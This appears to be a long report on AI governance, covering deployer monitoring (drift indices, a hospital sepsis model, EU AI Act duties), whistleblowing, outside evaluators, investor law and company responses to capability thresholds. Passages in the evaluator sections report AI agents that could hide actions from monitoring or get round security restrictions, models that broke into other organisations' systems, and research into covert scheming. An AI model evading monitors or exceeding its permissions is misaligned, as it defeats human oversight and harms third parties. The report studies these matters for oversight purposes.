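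A federal law could also remove some duties that states have created. Representative Lori Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), said the original FRONTIER Act would have brought the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws under federal control. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The newer bills leave stronger state laws in place, and Amodei now argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. If that view prevails, a developer could face both a federal order to stop a model and a state penalty for breaking the framework under which it should have stopped the model earlier.

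## Duties of the organisations that use AI systems

Hospitals, banks, police forces and government departments that buy AI systems have duties separate from those of the companies that train the models. These buyers usually can't inspect the models.

Organisations that use an AI system can still measure a lot from outside it. For example, a bank can check whether this month's loan applicants resemble earlier ones, how many the model rejects and, later, how many borrowers fail to repay. Repayment data is the best evidence of whether the model works, but it can take a year or more to arrive, so banks also look for earlier signs of trouble.

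### The population stability index

One such sign is drift, a change in the cases a model handles. The population stability index (PSI) measures it by sorting cases into groups and comparing each group's share with the share the bank expected:

PSI = sum over groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose a bank sorts applicants by the risk score its model gives them.

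| Group | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The products add up to about 0.14. By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher suggests the model may need rebuilding. These cut-offs come from credit scoring, where practitioners used them as rules of thumb and textbooks such as Naeem Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) passed them on. They don't correspond to any particular loss of money or accuracy.

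The PSI also depends on how staff define the groups. If the bank merged its medium-risk and high-risk groups, the same applicants would give a PSI of 0.09, just under the first cut-off. Small samples also cause false alarms. With ten groups and no real change, chance produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of cases. A hospital ward with 90 patients a month would average a PSI of about 0.10, while a bank with 90,000 applicants would average 0.0001.

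PSI also can't show whether the model's predictions are still accurate. If a recession triples defaults among low-risk applicants but the mix of scores stays the same, the PSI is zero. A bank that advertises to a new group of customers could get a high PSI from a model that still predicts repayment well.

The bank needs a rule that assigns specific duties, because a PSI of 0.14 on a dashboard does not by itself oblige anyone to act. For example, if the monthly PSI exceeds 0.10, the head of credit models must compare the model's predictions with recent missed payments within ten working days. If the predictions have become much worse, the head of lending must send affected applications to human staff. The rule names two people because the person who can judge the model may not have the authority to change how the bank lends.

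### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, sells hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising false alarms.

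*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). At Michigan, nurses raised concerns about the number of alerts, and the hospital acted within about seven weeks of the state's first confirmed COVID-19 cases on 10 March.

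The model was less accurate than Epic had reported, a less visible problem that took much longer to come to light. Wong and colleagues also tested it on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, yet missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

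That study came out in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered. In October 2022, three years after the study period ended, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

Nurses complain about the sepsis model's false alarms because they interrupt work, but a missed case produces no alert. To find missed cases, someone has to check the records of patients who had sepsis and count how many the model flagged. A hospital could require its head of quality to do this every quarter and set a minimum detection rate below which the hospital must act. It could also set a threshold on alerts per patient, which can be measured without knowing which patients had sepsis and without the developer's help. A limit of 1.5 times the normal rate would have caught the 2020 problem.

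Switching off a poor model carries risk. In the Michigan study, the alerts identified 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated promptly. A rule that requires a hospital to suspend such a tool should therefore also specify a replacement, such as extra checks by nurses.

American law obliges hospitals to act on only some failures of AI tools. If a hospital learns that a medical device may have contributed to a death, it must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. The rule covers only deaths and serious injuries involving products that count as medical devices, so a slow fall in accuracy alone wouldn't trigger it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance asking hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools.

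### The EU's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility more explicitly for the systems it calls high-risk, which include many tools for credit scoring, policing and medicine. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system in use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

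| What happens | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions | Continuous |
| The deployer has reason to think that proper use may present a risk | Deployer | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority | "Without undue delay" |
| The provider learns of the risk | Provider | Investigate, with the deployer if it reported the risk; inform the authority | Immediately |
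| The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Provider | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall it; inform deployers | Immediately |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| A serious incident occurs | Provider | Report it to the authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
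| The authority receives the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |

The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for when a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk. A bank with a PSI of 0.14 could reasonably keep lending while it investigates, but a hospital whose tool has stopped detecting sepsis probably couldn't keep using it. Since deployers must monitor systems according to the instructions for use, providers could settle some of these cases in advance by including thresholds in the instructions. Providers might hesitate to do so, because strict thresholds would make their products look unreliable and lead customers to suspend them more often.

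The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to correct a system that breaks the rules. To protect the evidence after a serious incident, the Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The simplest way to meet both requirements is to inform the authority, keep a copy of the failed version and then repair the system.

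The 15-day reporting deadline may start before the provider knows about the incident, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If the deployer's awareness is enough, a provider told on 10 March about an incident the deployer found on 1 March has only six days left to report it. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, in its account of a European Commission consultation on incident reporting, a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

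A bank meets its monitoring duty under the Act by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

Most of the chain doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, including those on corrective action and on deployers, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

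- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and many police tools
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities

Other systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a type and model, so a private hospital could buy a product in 2029 that falls outside the Act because the provider first sold it in 2027. This gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, perhaps including some that would make an old system safer.

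The postponement didn't include the articles on the provider's monitoring plan and incident reports, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system start later, so it's unclear which systems those articles cover until then. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates.

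### Government agencies, banks and police

Other rules specify who must act more precisely than the AI Act does, or give more detail on what happens after a bad result, but few do both. The table compares four sets of rules: OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office; the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank supervisors; the College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies*, for police in England and Wales; and two statements on monitoring from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency.

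| | Who answers for the system | Who sets the threshold | What follows a bad result | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Chief AI Officer oversees compliance; other officials accept the risk of each use | The agency | Stop using AI that lacks the required safeguards or whose risks the agency can't reduce | "Must" |
| US banks | People the bank chooses | The bank | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" | Not enforceable |
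| Police in England and Wales | Chief constable; a product manager monitors | The force | Human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee | "Should" |
| Australian government | People the agency chooses | The agency | Alerts to chosen people; operators intervene | "Must" for monitoring, "should" for alerts |

**US federal agencies.** The OMB memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, which include testing before use, impact assessments and "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" (ML Strategies, 2025). Brookings notes that the memorandum kept the monitoring requirement and the waiver process from the Biden administration's rules.

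The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. The officer can't delegate this responsibility. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

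The duty to stop using an AI system is clearest when an agency hasn't carried out the minimum practices. If the AI is "not performing at an appropriate level", the memorandum requires a plan to discontinue its use, but it doesn't define that level, so an agency could run every test, get a poor result and decide it was good enough. The memorandum also encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a program's results accept the risks, and those officials may be reluctant to give up a tool that saves them work. An independent review must take place before they accept the risks, which should help if the reviewers are willing to object.

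**Banks.** In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the supervisors also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes and acting when errors persist outside the bank's "established performance thresholds".

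That fits the PSI example well, but supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank could therefore ignore its own threshold for months and face no penalty unless the supervisor could show a more serious failing. For most banks, the pressure to act must come from their own policies and internal auditors.

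The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, though the supervisors expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bank may therefore have detailed supervisory advice for a simple scoring model but very little for an agent that answers customers. The supervisors plan to ask for information on such systems, according to KPMG (2026).

The College of Policing connects a threshold to a response most directly. If a tool breaches the threshold, the force should review, retest and retrain the tool and refer it back to its ethics committee. The College holds the chief constable accountable for AI the force buys and advises appointing a product manager to watch for drift. It doesn't say whether officers may keep using the tool during the review. If the tool helps decide whom to arrest, the force should settle that question before the first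 breach.

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor drift against predefined metrics and make sure operators know when, why and how to intervene. *Statement 37* recommends that they define alert thresholds, severity levels and who receives each alert. Making alert thresholds optional seems odd, because an agency could then measure drift every month without ever deciding how much is too much.

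### What the deployer sees and what the developer can change

The deployer usually sees a failure first, because its staff deal with the patients, borrowers or suspects. It can stop using the system, limit its use or add a human check. A bank can also apply what the guidance calls an overlay, such as lowering all of a model's credit limits by 10%. These measures don't repair the model. The hospital at Michigan could switch off the alerts, but Epic had to carry out the general overhaul.

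A single deployer also has too few cases to recognise some failures. Suppose a diagnostic tool that used to miss 10% of cases starts to miss 15%. A hospital with 40 cases a month would then expect six misses a month instead of four, but a tool that still missed only 10% would produce six or more in about one month in five. A developer with data from 100 such hospitals would see about 600 misses a month instead of 400, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce.

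The developer therefore needs its customers' results, and often doesn't have them. Under the EU's monitoring rule, deployers "may" provide the data, and their clearest duties to inform the provider begin only when they suspect a risk or find a serious incident. A hospital that noticed two extra misses might think it had nothing to report. Regular reports of errors and total cases would solve this, though hospitals would have to protect patients' privacy, and some might not want to give a supplier evidence of their mistakes.

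Forces also need information from their suppliers. The College of Policing warns forces to watch for supplier upgrades that could affect performance. After an upgrade, the force's earlier tests were done on a product it no longer uses, and its expected PSI shares may be wrong. The supplier may not have made the change, since many products now run on a general-purpose model from another company. That company's legal duties, described in the previous section, mostly concern much larger dangers than a decline in how well a tool does a task such as summarising witness statements.

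Testing without the developer's help is possible but limited. An OMB memorandum tells agencies that can't see a model's code or data to query the model and study its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method lets the vendor see the test data. The memorandum separately tells agencies to check that vendors aren't training their systems on test data. Agencies should probably hold back some test cases and run those themselves.

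Contracts can fill many of these gaps. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of an American framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, advises agencies to negotiate monitoring duties into their agreements with vendors. It also lists events after which a vendor should return for a full new assessment:

- an update that changes the system's core functions or decision logic
- use on new populations or for new purposes
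- evidence of systematic errors or worse performance
- signs of bias or a constitutional problem
- a change in the relevant laws or policies

A useful contract would also set a deadline for repairs, require notice before an upgrade and let the customer return to the previous version. Above all, the customer needs the right to suspend the system without paying a penalty. If a police force owes the full fee whether or not it uses a tool, the official who decides whether to suspend it has a reason to wait for more evidence. Large buyers can probably get such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's terms.

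Even a good contract can leave a task unassigned. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix that sets out each party's level of responsibility at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring. They tested the wider method that includes this matrix on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They acknowledge that this evidence is early, but filling in the matrix takes little effort. For the sepsis model, a hospital and its supplier could fill in one row for "counts missed patients" and another for "decides to retrain", and an empty cell would show them a duty neither had accepted.

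## Checks by staff, auditors and outside evaluators

Regulators learn of many breaches from the companies themselves, so a company that ignores its own threshold may not hear from a regulator for a long time. Employees and outside evaluators may know much sooner, and investors can sue a company that misled them. They can all act without waiting for a public official, but few of them can force a company to do anything.

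| Checker | What they can see | Whom they tell | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their own work; at Anthropic, at least 200 people can read the full Risk Report | The company, its board or public officials | An investigation, but no particular outcome |
| Reviewers of procedure | What the company did and when | The company | Nothing |
| Reviewers of a Risk Report | The report, with few or no redactions | The public | Nothing |
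| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | The models, data and staff that the company agrees to | The company, and the public after redactions | Nothing |
| Investors | The prospectus and later filings | A court | Compensation |

### Reports from staff

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an engineer who learns that a Risk Report went to the chief executive without the required internal criticism can report this by name or anonymously. Anthropic must offer more than one recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

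Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take proportionate action if the report proves true, and record its findings. Every quarter it must update the board on all such reports, including those it rejected. If it finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public.

The process depends heavily on that finding. If investigators wrongly dismiss the engineer's complaint, the board might not hear of it for three months, and by then the model could be on sale. But the quarterly update lets directors notice a pattern, such as five rejected complaints about the same team.

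Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It says it won't use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This promise doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so an employee who published internal test results might still get into legal trouble.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

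SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

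Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Anthropic doesn't promise monthly updates in its policy. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It lets staff report directly to the authorities, but protects them for going public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger.

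These protections are weakest when a company says it dismissed someone for another reason. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest. The stated reason for the firings was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified, but other employees may now be less willing to talk to an evaluator. Robinson's resignation drew attention to his concerns, but it also meant he could no longer spot problems from inside the company.

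### Reviews of procedure and reviews of judgement

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board, but is not asked to judge whether the report was right about the risk. A company could therefore pass every year with careless risk assessments. The compulsory audits in Illinois will have much the same limitation.

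Anthropic asks the reviewer of a Risk Report to assess the judgement in it. The reviewer says whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

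Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The rules exclude teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI developers. Partial dependence is harder to exclude, because a group that specialises in testing frontier models needs developers to keep inviting it back.

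METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found the evidence inadequate, a problem that checking dates and signatures would not have revealed. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, although a large speedup short of that could also be dangerous. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision. It recommended that readers use the review of the original, so the revision wouldn't hide what had been wrong.

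### METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR had very different levels of access when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether the company left out inconvenient evidence. The report's contents list also includes a review of this section by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

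Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR said its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

For the section on automated research, METR also had the private data behind its measurement of Anthropic's progress. METR could accept that the risk was low and still think the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold is meant to trigger more scrutiny before the danger becomes high.

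Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which covered, for example, the analysis behind METR's finding that no clear bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what was missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. Quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. This is a reasonable defence of redacting methods, but the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

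### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had already given outsiders considerable access, on widely varying terms.

| Work | Access | Company's control over publication |
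|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
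| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR (2026) warned readers about the June approval rule in a note on independence. The summer pilot's terms were worse in that respect because the company could redact a finding and the evaluator couldn't say so, which meant readers could mistake a censored report for a reassuring one. The two November arrangements avoid this by letting the evaluators tell readers about redactions.

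**Anthropic.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It requires evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

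**OpenAI.** Four groups signed agreements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey and had asked to analyse internal incidents.
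- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. If OpenAI ignored a threshold in its own framework, they would probably discover it only by accident.

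Critics say this isn't the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

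Apollo's publication terms limit what it can report from those conversations. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn that the missing information was about a week without monitoring.

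Disclosure is also the main remedy when an evaluator and a company disagree about a redaction. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and a reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. The terms thezvi quotes don't name a neutral person to settle such disputes. An arbitrator with access to the full report could decide whether a passage contained a trade secret without either side publishing it.

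Goodfire has the most obvious potential conflict of interest. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. This would matter less if Goodfire's work counted as technical help for OpenAI rather than as an independent check.

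### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These resemble parts of the three lines model that banks use.

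Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its rules, while an evaluator tests the models or the argument for their safety. Under that wording, a company could hire only one of the two. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as part of keeping the Accord, although none of them has an auditor's job.

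The Accord is a voluntary pledge that Congress never enacted, so neither the government nor a member of the public could sue a signatory for breaking it by failing to hire an auditor. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The government could still put pressure on a signatory, for example through federal contracts, or through the FTC if the company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

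### Investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes its approach to safety mostly as a source of risk. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will identify every capability it should restrict. In the 10 November version of the filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research.

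Investors who believe a prospectus misled them can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They must show that the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact or left out something needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable, but unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care.

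Suppose a company sells shares at $50 after falsely stating that outsiders had reviewed its latest risk assessment, and the shares are worth $40 when the buyers sue. The buyers can claim $10 a share, but they get only $4 if the company proves that $6 of the fall came from a general drop in the market. On 100 million shares, that is $400 million, far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

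Careful wording reduces this risk. An investor can't easily show that "we make judgement calls" is false, and a sincere opinion that a model is safe isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Warnings also help the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of 335 pages cover risk factors, including the possibility that models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures.

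But some courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If Anthropic had concluded that it had met the research threshold, it would have been risky to keep telling investors only that it "may imminently" meet it. Securities law can therefore pressure a company to announce such a conclusion sooner than its own policy requires.

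Section 11 compensates investors for misleading information, so a company that accurately disclosed a reckless decision would owe them nothing under it. Shareholders can normally vote out directors, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that a single share held for the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders couldn't outvote the founders, whether they wanted a safer company or one that released models faster.

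### What outside checks have changed

The clearest improvements so far came from outside reviews, before the reviewers published anything. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page private report and said it had repaired the flaws in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

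Preparing for an outside check can also reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

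The effect of publicity itself is harder to separate from other causes. METR published its finding that earlier models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's research threshold, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's finding influenced the announcement, though Anthropic also had to consider its legal duties to investors, and its filing had already warned that the threshold was close.

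Amodei describes more specifically how reputation works. When new recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. Amodei has an interest in the claim being true and gives no figures, but researchers could test it by surveying recruits and comparing company policies before and after the recruits gave their reasons. Altman's September pledge fits the pattern, since it followed Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms in November were narrower, which suggests that a competitor may be more willing to copy the announcement than to adopt the practice.

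Publicity has the least influence on a release that a company has already decided on. Neither of two METR reviews obliged Anthropic to wait. METR's critical review of the February Risk Report came out in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months. In November, Anthropic published the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's findings on its research threshold.

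An outside reviewer could have more influence without getting a veto. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider a Risk Report. It could also hold back a highly capable model until the reviewer has published or 30 days have passed, so that a slow reviewer couldn't block the release indefinitely. The company could still release the model against the reviewer's published advice, but customers, staff and regulators could read the objection first.

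## What companies did when thresholds were reached

In most public cases, the company acted before concluding that its model had crossed the threshold. The cases date from February 2025 to November 2026, and nearly all involve Anthropic or OpenAI.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that he was under pressure because competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch and ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

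If the test results had been the opposite, Anthropic would have had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the release until stronger protections were ready. Amodei later described even the short delay as painful.

Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its Critical Capability Levels to give itself time to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for hacking that spring. In its technical report on the model, Google judged that versions released within a few months might reach the critical level, and said it had sped up its work on protections. Its framework required a response plan after such an alert but let the company decide what the plan contained. Google didn't publish the date of the result or name the people who approved the plan.

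Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and this time extra testing had not cleared the model. In one trial, people using it wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model was over its weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models, so its 2025 policy required it to treat the model as over. The decision was up to Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer.

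Opus 4 therefore launched with filters that block help with weapons and with tighter security for its weights. Anthropic had these protections ready on launch day because it had started early, publishing an outline of them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. It had also loosened the security standard on insider attacks eight days before the launch.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and operate software. The company rated the model High, its threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It launched the model with monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching this threshold and described the safeguards it was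 preparing.

The first High rating in cybersecurity followed the same pattern. On 23 January 2026, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would reach that level soon, according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). Thirteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI added monitoring and limited some advanced security work to vetted users. A watchdog later complained that other required safeguards were missing.

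In both of its cases, OpenAI chose to rate the model High. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The company could have waited for firmer evidence before giving that rating and released either model without the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework's wording is slightly narrower, requiring safeguards during development if a model "reaches" Critical. OpenAI applied this rule when it had not yet decided that Astra had reached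 that level.

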